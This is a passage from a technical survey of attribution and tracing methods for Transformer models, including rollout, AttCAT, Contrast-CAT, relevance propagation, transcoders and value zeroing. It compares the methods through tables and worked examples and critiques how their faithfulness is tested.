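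RIFT also mostly separates relevant words from irrelevant ones. In the synthetic tasks, a score that only marked the relevant records would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though their effects were small and harder to measure.

### Vector lengths on the strongest route

RIFT uses plain attention weights, so it challenges the idea that a good trace needs vector magnitudes. Jin and colleagues also tried weighting the connections by the lengths of the value vectors:

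| Prompts | Attention weights | Weighted by vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks, range over seven datasets | 0.52–0.63 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Wikipedia questions, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Including lengths made almost no difference on the synthetic tasks and made results somewhat worse on natural text, mainly in Qwen3. Jin and colleagues conclude that the plain attention graph is enough. A more complete measure, the sensitivity of each block's output to each input, didn't help either. It gave 0.51 and 0.60 on the two datasets where they report it, compared with 0.53 and 0.63 for attention weights.

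This is good evidence that vector lengths are unnecessary for finding the word from which a model copies an answer. It is weaker evidence for other uses, partly because the test left out the tokens that most need the length correction. In BERT, the largest mismatches between attention weight and vector length were at separators and punctuation, and in current language models they are at the first token. All 12 tokens scored in each prompt were words or answer letters from the text.

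The experiment also provides little evidence about the size of the skip connection. RIFT gives the skip connection and attention equal weight, but this choice hardly affects the ranking when the best route has one jump. If attention's share fell from a half to a fifth, the resistance of every jump would rise by the same factor. Two words read in the same layer would keep their order as long as their skip steps had about the same resistance. In rollout, by contrast, the skip share compounds with every layer.

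The skip share also determines how many jumps a typical route makes. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that rollout is equivalent to averaging over random routes that use attention in each layer with probability λ and the skip connection otherwise. With equal mixing, a route through 28 layers uses attention 14 times on average, whereas the best route to the answer in Jin and colleagues' prompts usually uses it once. A smaller, measured λ would give more weight to routes with few jumps. Jin and colleagues compared RIFT only with the standard equal-mixing version, so rollout's poor results might be partly due to the wrong skip share rather than to adding up routes.

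They acknowledge other limits. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, 448 of the 576 were synthetic, and every answer was a single token. On the Wikipedia questions, they scored only prompts that the model answered correctly. They also didn't test the versions of rollout and attention flow that adjust for position, which Abnar and Zuidema had recommended for causal models.

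## Gradient and relevance methods that use features and skip connections

Tracking a contribution vector for every pair of tokens through a whole model takes a lot of computation. A single backward pass computes the gradient of the target score with respect to every hidden state, and this gradient automatically includes the skip connections.

### What a gradient includes

For a block F with a skip connection, y = x + F(x), the derivative is

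∂y/∂x = I + F′(x)

The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and F′(x) from the block. Over several blocks, the chain rule multiplies these sums. If hidden states were single numbers and two successive blocks had slopes of 0.2 and 0.3, the derivative would be

(1 + 0.2)(1 + 0.3) = 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.06 = 1.56

Each of the four terms is a route: past both blocks, through either one alone, or through both. BERT-base has 24 blocks and therefore more than 16 million such routes, even without distinguishing between heads, and the backward pass adds them all up. Nobody has to choose a share for the skip connection, as in rollout. (In a post-norm model, the derivatives of the normalizations also multiply every route, so the skip term is no longer exactly I.)

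A gradient measures how fast the target changes with each coordinate, not how much of that coordinate is present. Multiplying the two brings in magnitude:

score of h = Σₖ hₖ · ∂(target)/∂hₖ

For a hidden state h = (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.5), the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Doubling h with the same gradient would double the score to 0.2. If the target is a fixed linear function of h, the score is exactly the signed projection. Otherwise, it is a linear estimate of how much the target would fall if h were set to zero.

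### AttCAT

Qiang and colleagues built their 2022 method, AttCAT, on this product. The idea comes from Grad-CAM, which weights the features in the last layer of an image network by their gradients. AttCAT works as follows:

1. Run the model and keep the hidden state of every token after every layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to each of these hidden states.
3. Multiply each hidden state by its gradient, coordinate by coordinate. Qiang and colleagues call the result CAT.
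4. Multiply CAT by the token's attention weights in that layer and average over the heads.
5. Add up the results from all layers.

With the coordinates added up, the score of token i is

AttCATᵢ = Σₗ ᾱᵢˡ Σₖ hᵢₖˡ · ∂(logit)/∂hᵢₖˡ

where ᾱᵢˡ is the token's average attention weight in layer l. This is presumably the attention the token receives, because the weights with which it reads other tokens add up to 1 for every token and couldn't affect the ranking.

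Unlike Grad-CAM, AttCAT keeps negative scores. For the sentence "i do not like this movie", which BERT classified as negative, "not" scored 0.72 and "like" scored −0.37.

One baseline was TransAtt, a relevance method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The table gives AOPC for BERT-base, averaged over removal levels. QQP is a paraphrase recognition task, and Amazon consists of product reviews.

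| Method | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Rollout | 0.286 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.324 | 0.277 | 0.331 |
| Attention weights × their gradients | 0.351 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.346 | 0.439 | 0.310 |
| TransAtt | 0.354 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.415 | 0.434 | 0.421 |
| CAT | 0.352 | 0.134 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
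| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.528 |

AttCAT leads on five of the six datasets, by a wide margin on IMDB (0.528 against 0.421 for TransAtt). On QQP it does slightly worse than plain attention weights, but all the methods score about the same there.

AttCAT has the best log-odds on all six datasets. On QQP and MNLI, however, every method's log-odds score is positive. Taken at face value, this means that replacing the top-scored words with padding made the model more confident in its original prediction on average. Replacing AttCAT's words raised the model's confidence the least, which is weak evidence that they were the important ones.

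Qiang and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of tokens changes with the class being explained. They use the term "confidence" for the rank correlation between the token scores for the predicted class and those for another class, and lower is better. On SST-2 it was 0.018 for AttCAT and 0.336 for TransAtt. Random scores would also give a value near zero, so the measure can identify a method that ignores the class but can't show that a method's scores are right.

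### What AttCAT's results leave open

Qiang and colleagues criticize attention-based methods for ignoring magnitudes and the skip connection, but their experiments don't test either point. They remove only the attention weight, which turns AttCAT into CAT. Testing magnitude would require a version that uses the gradient without the hidden state, and testing the skip connection would require blocking it in the backward pass. The attention-only baselines lack both magnitudes and gradients, so their low scores don't show which omission matters.

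In BERT, multiplying by the hidden state mostly adds information about which coordinates are large, and probably little about differences in length between tokens. Each hidden state is the output of a layer normalization, which gives every token's vector the same length before applying the learned gain. The large differences in length that norm-based analysis found were in the transformed vectors.

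AttCAT multiplies a layer's attention weights by the hidden states that leave the layer. This is odd because those weights apply to the hidden states that enter it, and because the gradient already includes the attention weights of all later layers. The resulting scores therefore don't add up to the class logit, even approximately.

Rollout and TransAtt both accounted for skip connections before AttCAT did, by adding an identity matrix in every layer, although Qiang and colleagues write that existing techniques had not considered skip connections. AttCAT has no separate term for them and includes them only through the gradient, as any gradient method does. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) still mistakenly lists residual paths among the things rollout ignores.

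A more basic problem is that AttCAT credits each hidden state entirely to the token at its position. At BERT-base's average mixing ratio, only about 29% of a position's content would still come from its own token after six layers, if content that left the position never returned. In the last layer, the words get no credit because the classifier reads only the classification token, so the gradient is zero at every other position, as Chefer and colleagues point out.

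Adding up scores across layers also counts the same contribution repeatedly. Suppose words P and Q each contribute 1 to the class logit, but P's information moves to the classification token in layer 3 and Q's in layer 11. If we ignore the attention weights, P scores 1 after each of layers 1 and 2, for a total of 2, while Q scores 1 after each of layers 1 to 10, for a total of 10. Q gets five times P's score, even though the two words contribute equally, because its information moves to the classification token later.

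Qiang and colleagues defend the sum with a heat map of one sentence, in which rollout's scores are all nearly zero. But small scores can still rank the tokens correctly, so the heat map doesn't show that adding is better than multiplying.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, ran CAT and AttCAT on more models. These are their AOPC results, which they summarize a little differently, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful:

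| Model and dataset | Attention weights | CAT | AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.386 | 0.452 | 0.461 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.335 | 0.632 | 0.644 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.260 | 0.461 | 0.454 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.272 | 0.452 | 0.449 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.303 | 0.243 | 0.221 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.163 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.395 |
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | 0.132 | 0.363 | 0.368 |

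The attention weights now make almost no difference, and gradient times hidden state accounts for most of the method's performance. On IMDB with BERT, the weights raise AOPC by 0.012, compared with 0.122 in the original experiment.

AttCAT can also fail badly. On IMDB with GPT-2, removing the tokens it scored highest lowered the predicted probability by only 0.043, while removing the lowest-scored tokens first lowered it by 0.679. The ranking is nearly reversed, so AttCAT seems to find the important tokens but give them the wrong sign.

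### Contrast-CAT

Han and colleagues suspected that part of each hidden state has nothing to do with the class being explained. Contrast-CAT removes this part by subtracting a reference hidden state R before multiplying by the gradient:

Σₗ ᾱᵢˡ Σₖ (hᵢₖˡ − Rᵢₖˡ) · ∂(logit)/∂hᵢₖˡ

The reference is the hidden state, at the same position and layer, of a training text for which the model gives the target class a probability below 0.001. For the negative text "It is very slow", one reference text is "It is a whole lot of fun". The score therefore reflects what distinguishes this text from a clearly positive one. The comparison pairs each word with whatever word is at the same position in the reference text.

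Han and colleagues use 30 references per class, which gives 30 sets of scores for each text. For each set, they remove the top-scored tokens one at a time and measure how far the class probability falls. They keep only the sets whose average fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean, and average those.

Contrast-CAT reached an AOPC of 0.654 on SST-2 and 0.738 on IMDB with BERT, well above AttCAT. Averaging each version over Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB shows where the improvement comes from:

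| Version | Without attention weights | With attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| No reference (CAT and AttCAT) | 0.502 | 0.526 |
| 30 references | 0.506 | 0.556 |
| 30 references, best sets selected | not reported | 0.696 |

About four-fifths of the lead over AttCAT comes from the selection step. This step chooses scores by a deletion test on the same text and model as the AOPC evaluation. Any method that can produce several rankings could get a similar advantage by keeping those that do best on such a test. The contrast itself adds 0.03 with attention weights and almost nothing without them.

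AOPC on SST-2 still depends on the choice of reference. It fell to 0.089 with references from the same class as the text, because subtracting them removes much of the evidence for that class. Randomly chosen references gave 0.433, which is lower than AttCAT's score.

### Relevance at a skip connection

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the target score at the output and distributes it backward. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from anything assigned to biases, a property called conservation.

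*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to Transformers but stopped at the attention heads, because its purpose was to rank heads rather than tokens. Chefer and colleagues continued through all the layers, so they had to find a rule for the skip connection.

If a coordinate of the output is the sum of a skip value u and an attention value v, and has relevance R, the proportional rule gives

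skip: R · u / (u + v), attention: R · v / (u + v)

Chefer and colleagues proved that this conserves relevance, but both parts become enormous when u and v nearly cancel, the same problem that UNPACK's minimum denominator addresses. The table divides a relevance of 2 in three cases, with the skip's part first and attention's part second:

| Skip value | Attention value | Proportional | Half each | Rule of Chefer and colleagues |
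|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | −2.9 | 60 and −58 | 1 and 1 | 1.02 and 0.98 |

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes a common remedy for near-cancellation, which is to stabilize small denominators with a constant ε. With ε = 0.1, the parts in the last row become 30 and −29, which add up to only 1, so half of the relevance is lost.

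*A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) gives each branch half, which avoids the division. But like equal mixing in rollout, this ignores how much each branch contributed.

Chefer and colleagues instead rescale each branch's total relevance in proportion to its absolute value. They take these totals over all tokens and coordinates, so the single numbers in the table simplify their rule. The rescaling keeps the totals between 0 and R but loses their signs, so an attention value of −1 gets the same positive relevance as +1, even though the −1 works against the skip connection.

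Writing the relevance of y = u + v as y · g, where g is a gradient or a modified gradient, avoids the division and keeps the sign. The proportional parts are then u · g and v · g. In the last row, g = 1 gives the sum a relevance of 0.1 and the branches 3 and −2.9. Relevance explodes only when it no longer shrinks along with the value it belongs to. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements AttnLRP, the relevance method from 2024, in this form, as the input times a gradient with modified derivatives, so the skip connection needs no special rule.

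TransAtt doesn't use the relevance that reaches the input. It takes the relevance R of each attention matrix A and combines the layers much as rollout does:

Ā = I + average over heads of ( ∇A ⊙ R )⁺

Here ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and ⁺ sets negative products to zero. Multiplying the matrices Ā across all layers gives the final scores. The skip connection has a fixed weight of 1 in this product, regardless of its magnitude in the model.

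Chefer and colleagues tested TransAtt on images with ViT-base, using two of the measures from the TokenTM experiments:

| Method | Accuracy while removing top pixels (lower is better) | Correctly separated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | 73.5% |
| Relevance propagated to the input | 41.94 | 51.1% |
| TransAtt | 17.03 | 79.7% |
| TransAtt, last attention layer only | 18.01 | 78.3% |
| TransAtt, attention weights instead of gradients | 18.23 | 77.7% |

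The last attention layer alone does nearly as well as the full method, so multiplying across layers adds little. None of the variants removes the rescaling or the identity matrix. As with AttCAT, the results support the method as a whole but don't show that its treatment of skip connections helps.

### Relevance through attention and normalization

Attention multiplies weights by transformed values, and both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.2 multiplies a transformed value of 3, the product is 0.6, but gradient times input assigns 0.6 to each, for a total of 1.2. Chefer and colleagues correct this doubling with the same rescaling they use at skip connections.

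Conservative propagation, the method behind CP-LRP, treats the attention weight as a constant and gives all 0.6 to the transformed value. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), AttnLRP also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so like UNPACK it can credit a token for attracting attention. For the multiplications in gated blocks such as SwiGLU, *RelP* (2025) describes a half-rule that gives each factor an equal share. In the earlier example, with a gate of 2 and a value of 3, each factor gets 3, half of their product, as with integrated gradients.

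Normalization causes a larger violation of conservation. Doubling a hidden state doesn't change its normalized version, so nothing computed from the normalized version changes either. Gradient times input, summed over all coordinates, is therefore exactly zero, whatever the target score is.

In the toy case, token C's state is the sum of (0.14, 0) from A, (0.60, 0) from B and (0, 2.10) from C. The target here is the first coordinate after RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1, which is 0.74/1.57 = 0.47.

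| Token | Ordinary gradient | Denominator held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| C | −0.42 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.47 |

The ordinary gradient correctly reflects C's effect. C's long vector raises the denominator and so lowers the target, which would be 1.41 without C. But the gradient's scores always add up to zero, so they can't be parts of the target score. AttnLRP and conservative propagation therefore both hold the denominator at its observed value, which makes the scores add up to the target but hides C's effect.

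The same problem affects AttCAT in a pre-norm model. At the position where the model makes its prediction, gradient times hidden state sums to zero just before the final normalization. This might contribute to AttCAT's failure on GPT-2 but can't fully explain it, because AttCAT works better on Llama 2, which is also pre-norm.

Arras and colleagues note that early relevance methods for Transformers left out the feed-forward block. They describe an identity rule that passes relevance through the activation function unchanged. Splitting this relevance in proportion to the function's inputs gives each input its value times g(z)/z, the same slope from the origin that DecompX uses. Relevance propagation with fixed attention weights and denominators is therefore essentially DecompX computed backward, and it needs only one backward pass per target.

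Results in *LibraGrad* (2024) are consistent with this. On four perturbation scores, where a random ranking gets about 50, conservative propagation scored 62 to 67 and DecompX scored 63 to 68. Ordinary gradient times input scored 57 to 62, and LibraGrad's modified gradients raised this to 69 to 79. Because the network in this comparison was an MLP-Mixer, which has skip connections but no attention, the results support modifying gradients in general but not any particular rule for attention.

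Activation patching is slow because it runs the model once for every patched component, so researchers often estimate a component's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient with respect to that activation. RelP replaces that gradient with the coefficient from relevance propagation.

### Tracing with transcoders

AttCAT and TransAtt both have trouble with credit for hidden states that already contain earlier layers' work. Transcoder tracing instead gives credit to the separate vectors that the blocks add. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replace a feed-forward block with a wider one trained to produce nearly the same output while using few of its units at a time. They call these units features. Feature i has a vector eᵢ that determines when it is active and a vector dᵢ that it adds to the hidden state:

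activation zᵢ = ReLU( eᵢ · x + bᵢ ), output = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + constant

The skip connection carries zᵢdᵢ unchanged to every later layer. Leaving normalization aside, its direct contribution to the input of a later feature k is

zᵢ · ( dᵢ · eₖ )

If the activation is 4 and the inner product is 0.5, the contribution is 2. The inner product doesn't depend on the text, so it also describes how the two features are connected in general. For a route through an attention head, the contribution is the attention weight times the inner product of the head's transformed vector with eₖ. Repeating the calculation for the strongest contributors leads back toward the input tokens. A sum over these vectors counts each addition only once, unlike AttCAT's sum over hidden states.

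In one test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a GPT-2 Small feature responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They traced strong contributions to it from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it most did include such semicolons, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

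Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to Transformers that generate images from text. For one particular input, they make three changes to the model:

1. Each normalization still subtracts the mean but keeps its observed denominator.
2. Each attention block keeps its observed attention weights.
3. A transcoder replaces each feed-forward block, and a stored correction supplies whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

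None of these affects the model's output for that input. If the set of active features is also fixed, the input to any chosen feature is exactly the sum of a constant and the contributions from earlier features, stored corrections and input embeddings. One backward pass computes all these contributions, and the skip connections stay unchanged.

Contributions can add up exactly and still leave much of the total unexplained. In the simplified graphs for features that process the image, identified features supplied 46% of the total, input embeddings 12% and error terms 30%. Mazur and colleagues lost the remaining 12% by dropping weak connections. For features that process the text, identified features supplied 84%.

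Fixing the attention weights leaves out why the model attends where it does, a limitation that Dunefsky and colleagues and Mazur and colleagues both acknowledge. In the original toy case, let the target be the first coordinate before normalization, 0.74. A supplies +0.14 of it. But increasing the score that A's key gets before the softmax would lower the target, at a rate of

0.70 · (0.2 − 0.74) = −0.38

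because A would take weight from B, whose transformed vector is much longer. The corresponding rate for B is +0.45. A trace with fixed attention weights includes A's positive contribution and misses this opposing effect. It also can't show which earlier features made A's key attract so much attention.

Interventions give some evidence that the traced features matter despite these omissions. Image models often draw objects in their usual color even when the prompt asks for another, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen either from the traced graph or because they tended to be active at the same time. Suppressing the features from the graph produced the requested color in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for the features active at the same time, but this difference was not statistically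 significant. It also destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

The features a trace identifies also depend on its target. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced both the next token's logit in Gemma 2 2B and the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects toxicity from the model's hidden state. Removing the features found only for the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing those found only for the logit changed the predicted token every time and left the average probe score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for a probe that detects true statements, where removing the features found only for the probe changed the predicted token in 25% of cases.

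## Testing whether a trace is faithful

A trace can account for every part of a layer and still highlight the wrong tokens. The steps below test for this, starting with the check that takes the least work.

1. Add up the contributions. At every position and layer, the contribution vectors plus any bias terms should equal the hidden state, up to rounding error. Signed token scores plus any bias or error terms should equal the target score. This catches mistakes such as crediting a skip path that carries a mixture to a single token. It can't show that a split is right. Rollout and ALTI pass automatically, since their shares add up to 1 whatever the model does.
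2. Fix the target score before looking at any results. If the model first predicts "negative" and switches to "positive" after an intervention, the target is still the score for "negative".
3. Intervene on the tokens and compare the effects with the scores.
4. Run the same test on random scores, raw attention weights and token position. Position needs two versions, nearest first and earliest first, because a trace can be biased either way. RIFT's replacement experiment included token distance for this reason.
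5. Remove one correction at a time and keep everything else the same. One can replace vector lengths with plain attention weights, the measured skip share with one half, or the normalization's gains with 1. The feed-forward block can be left out while keeping the skip path around it. Corrections can interact, as in GlobEnc's ablations, where the first normalization lowered agreement with gradients until the second joined it. It therefore helps to add the corrections to a simple method as well as removing them from the full one.

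Published tests often omit one of the last two steps. For example, AttCAT's deletion scores isolate the effect of its attention weights, but not the effect of feature magnitude or the skip connection.

### Three interventions on the same token

The choice of intervention can reverse a result. In the toy case, token C reads A, B and itself with weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the target is the first coordinate of C's state after the skip connection. Here are three ways to intervene on A:

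| Intervention on A | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | |
| Set its value vector to zero, keep its attention weight | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Delete it | 2.00 | +1.26 |
| Replace it with a token whose transformed vector is (1, 0), at the same weight | 1.30 | +0.56 |

Setting A's value vector to zero removes exactly the 0.14 that A contributes. Deleting A also removes its key, so the softmax divides A's weight between B and C. B's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.67, and B's long vector pushes the target up. A therefore appears to support the target under the first intervention but oppose it under the second.

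Neither result is wrong. A decomposition with fixed attention weights describes what A supplied, so the way to test it is to zero the value vector. Testing a claim that the model would have answered differently without a word requires changing the word itself.

Deletion also shifts the positions of later tokens and can leave text or images unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction score may drop sharply because the input is damaged rather than because evidence was removed. Masking keeps the positions but can create equally unusual inputs. Removing the same number of random tokens gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from damage alone.

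Replacing a word with another of the same kind keeps the input natural, but the result measures the difference between the two words. In the last row, a substitute with the transformed vector (−1, 0) would lower the target by 0.84 instead of raising it. Effects also varied between substitutes in RIFT's experiment, so it makes sense to average over several. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) list inconsistent choices of substitute among the reasons image attribution studies report conflicting results.

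### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* turns the first of these interventions into a score for every pair of tokens. For a chosen layer and source token j, value zeroing works as follows:

1. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head of the layer.
2. Keep all queries, keys and attention weights, and leave the skip connection intact.
3. Compute the rest of the layer as usual, including both normalizations and the feed-forward block.
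4. Compare each position's new output with its original output.

The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos( x′ᵢ without j's value, x′ᵢ )

Recomputing the layer once gives token j's scores for all positions. The feed-forward block runs normally, so its non-linear function doesn't have to be split among tokens.

In the toy case, without the normalization and the feed-forward block, the distances at C are 0.037 for B, 0.0018 for A and 0.0001 for C's own value vector. B's share is 95%, although its weighted vector is only about four times as long as A's. This is because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of a small angle. The ranking is sensible, but the shares are not proportions of the hidden state. The ranking may not depend much on the distance measure, since Euclidean distance gave the same pattern of results in BERT.

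C's own score is tiny because zeroing its value vector removes only what C contributes through attention. The much longer vector that C contributes through the skip connection stays in place. Value zeroing therefore can't measure a mixing ratio, and combining its scores across layers means either taking the skip connection's share from another source or leaving it out.

The test also understates the effect of attention sinks. A sink's value vector is short, so zeroing it changes little, and because the attention weights stay fixed, the test doesn't measure how the sink reduces other tokens' contributions.

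### What value zeroing says about norm-based scores

To test value zeroing, the researchers used their 4,276 grammar sentences, such as the one with "do" or "does" masked. They used half of the sentences to fine-tune a second copy of BERT and the other half for testing. They then replaced each input word with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct form fell. The table gives the rank correlation between these effects and several scores, combined across layers by rollout:

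| Score | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lengths with the skip connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Lengths with skip and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Vector lengths give clearly better results than attention weights. Adding the skip connection removes more than half of that improvement in the original BERT and almost all of it in the fine-tuned copy, and adding the first normalization makes the result even worse. In GlobEnc's ablations, however, the skip connection greatly improved agreement with gradients. The two experiments use different tasks and standards of comparison, so neither shows that the skip connection helps or hurts in general.

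Within one layer, the skip connection can't change the ranking of the other words by vector length, because it adds a vector only to the masked position's own contribution. The fall from 0.19 to 0.03 must therefore come from the masked position's rank or from how rollout combines the layers. Because a masked position starts with the same embedding in every sentence, its own vector can be long and still carry little information, at first, about whether the verb should be singular or plural.

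The same effect distorts another test in the paper, which measures the share of the total score that goes to the decisive word in each layer. A large score for the masked position leaves a smaller share for every other word, even if the layer uses the decisive word. If the test uses rankings instead, the masked position can rank first and push the decisive word to second.

The paper makes a related objection to the mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues. The skip connection dominates that ratio, but from the second layer on, the skip connection carries a hidden state that already contains context. This is a good reason not to read a low ratio as a lack of context in the hidden state. The ratio still correctly describes how much new information one attention block adds from other positions.

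Value zeroing has the highest correlations, at 0.26 and 0.31, but these are still low. Its lead could come from including the feed-forward block, taking direction into account or leaving the skip connection out of the comparison. ALTI, which also takes direction into account but doesn't include the feed-forward block, reaches 0.17 and 0.19. A version of value zeroing that stopped before the feed-forward block would show how much the block adds, but the comparison of methods doesn't include one.

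The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the required number (singular or plural) from the masked position's hidden state. Across layers, probe performance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with value zeroing's score for the decisive word, 0.52 with vector length and −0.35 with length plus the skip connection. The correlation with gradient×input was −0.96, which the researchers treat as evidence against using gradients to analyze single layers.

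That conclusion seems too strong. A probe measures information that has already reached the masked position, while the gradient at the decisive word's position measures what later layers will still draw from that position. As the information moves, probe performance should rise and the gradient should fall. The more convincing evidence for value zeroing is that, in the fine-tuned model, probe performance jumped at layers 4 and 9, where value zeroing also scored the decisive word higher.

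### When deletion tests can't recognize noise

Random scores are a useful check on the test itself. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, included them in a comparison of ten attribution methods on three vision Transformers. Under common deletion measures, random scores looked about as good as real methods and beat some of them, including TransAtt and AttCAT. (The lead author also worked on TokenTM.)

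For one of Wu and colleagues' images, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the predicted class's probability by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by TransAtt, attention weights or random numbers. Removing more pixels could hardly lower it further, so all three methods got high AOPC scores. They suspect that much of the drop occurs because removing so many pixels produces images unlike the training data.

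Their alternative is the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, or SaCo. It sorts the pixels by score, divides them into K groups of equal size and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. The other groups stay intact. For every pair of groups, SaCo checks whether the one with the higher total score s also causes the larger drop in probability:

SaCo = Σ ± (sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

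For each pair of groups, SaCo adds the difference between their total scores if removing the higher-scoring group lowers the probability at least as much as removing the other, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing by the sum of the differences gives a result between −1 and 1. Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The first group is correctly ranked above the other two, which adds 3 and 5. The second is wrongly ranked above the third, which subtracts 2. SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6.

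Random scores get a SaCo of about zero on all three datasets, as they should. SaCo's rank correlation with four older measures was only 0.18 to 0.22, while those measures correlated at 0.48 with each other on average. This shows that SaCo measures something different from the older measures, but it doesn't show that SaCo is a better measure of faithfulness.

SaCo can also mislead because it depends on the sizes of the scores. If a method exaggerated its scores so that the group totals became 36, 9 and 1, SaCo would rise to 0.77 even though the ranking and the measured drops stayed the same. Because SaCo removes each group alone, it can also miss evidence that appears in two groups when either one is enough for the prediction.

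The number of groups matters too. These are results on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, averaged over the three models:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransAtt | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| AttCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

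TransAtt scores much higher than AttCAT on SaCo with five groups but lower with twenty, so a single SaCo value is not enough to choose between them.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of an attention-based method one at a time, using ten groups. Attention weights from the last layer scored 0.18, and combining the layers raised this to 0.25. Adding gradients to the last layer alone gave 0.38, and doing both gave 0.46. Adding gradients therefore helped more than combining layers. The experiment didn't test vector magnitude or a measured skip share.

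The order in which pixels are removed can also change how well a method scores. Integrated gradients did best on three measures that remove the highest-scored pixels first, and worst on one that removes the lowest-scored first. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that deletion measures are inconsistent. Another explanation is that a method can find the few most important regions but rank the rest badly. If so, the two orders test different parts of the ranking, and one should report both.

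### Rankings that don't transfer between models

Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 images. One classifier was a convolutional network, which combines neighboring pixels instead of using attention, and the others were vision Transformers of several designs. The full comparison excludes rollout and AttnLRP because they don't work on all eight models. The researchers ran those two on ViT-B/16 alone, the only model with the standard attention design that both methods require.

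One measure, faithfulness correlation, is computed by replacing random sets of 224 features and testing whether sets with higher scores cause larger changes in the output. The average correlation for every method and model was between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test across the eight models found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

The settings explain much of this, because each image's correlation comes from only 20 random sets. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, and the measured standard deviations were 0.22 to 0.25, so a single image's score is almost entirely noise. Averages over 1,000 images should be much more precise. Some differences between methods within a model may therefore be real, but different methods do better in different models.

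The researchers also took the absolute value of every score before testing, so evidence against a class from signed methods looked like evidence for it. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence of what signed attributions can do.

Other measures did separate the methods, but the rankings changed from model to model. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between two models' rankings of the methods was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM++, a method designed for convolutional networks, scored 0.97 on the convolutional network and 0.49 on ViT-B/16.

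A result of 0.49 is worse than chance, because the boxes are so large that a random pixel falls inside one about 61% of the time. A stricter test measures how much of the total score falls within the object's exact outline, where the random level is 0.18. On one Transformer, Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game but 0.51 on the stricter test. Both tests compare the scores with the object's location, not with what the model used, so even a high result wouldn't prove faithfulness.

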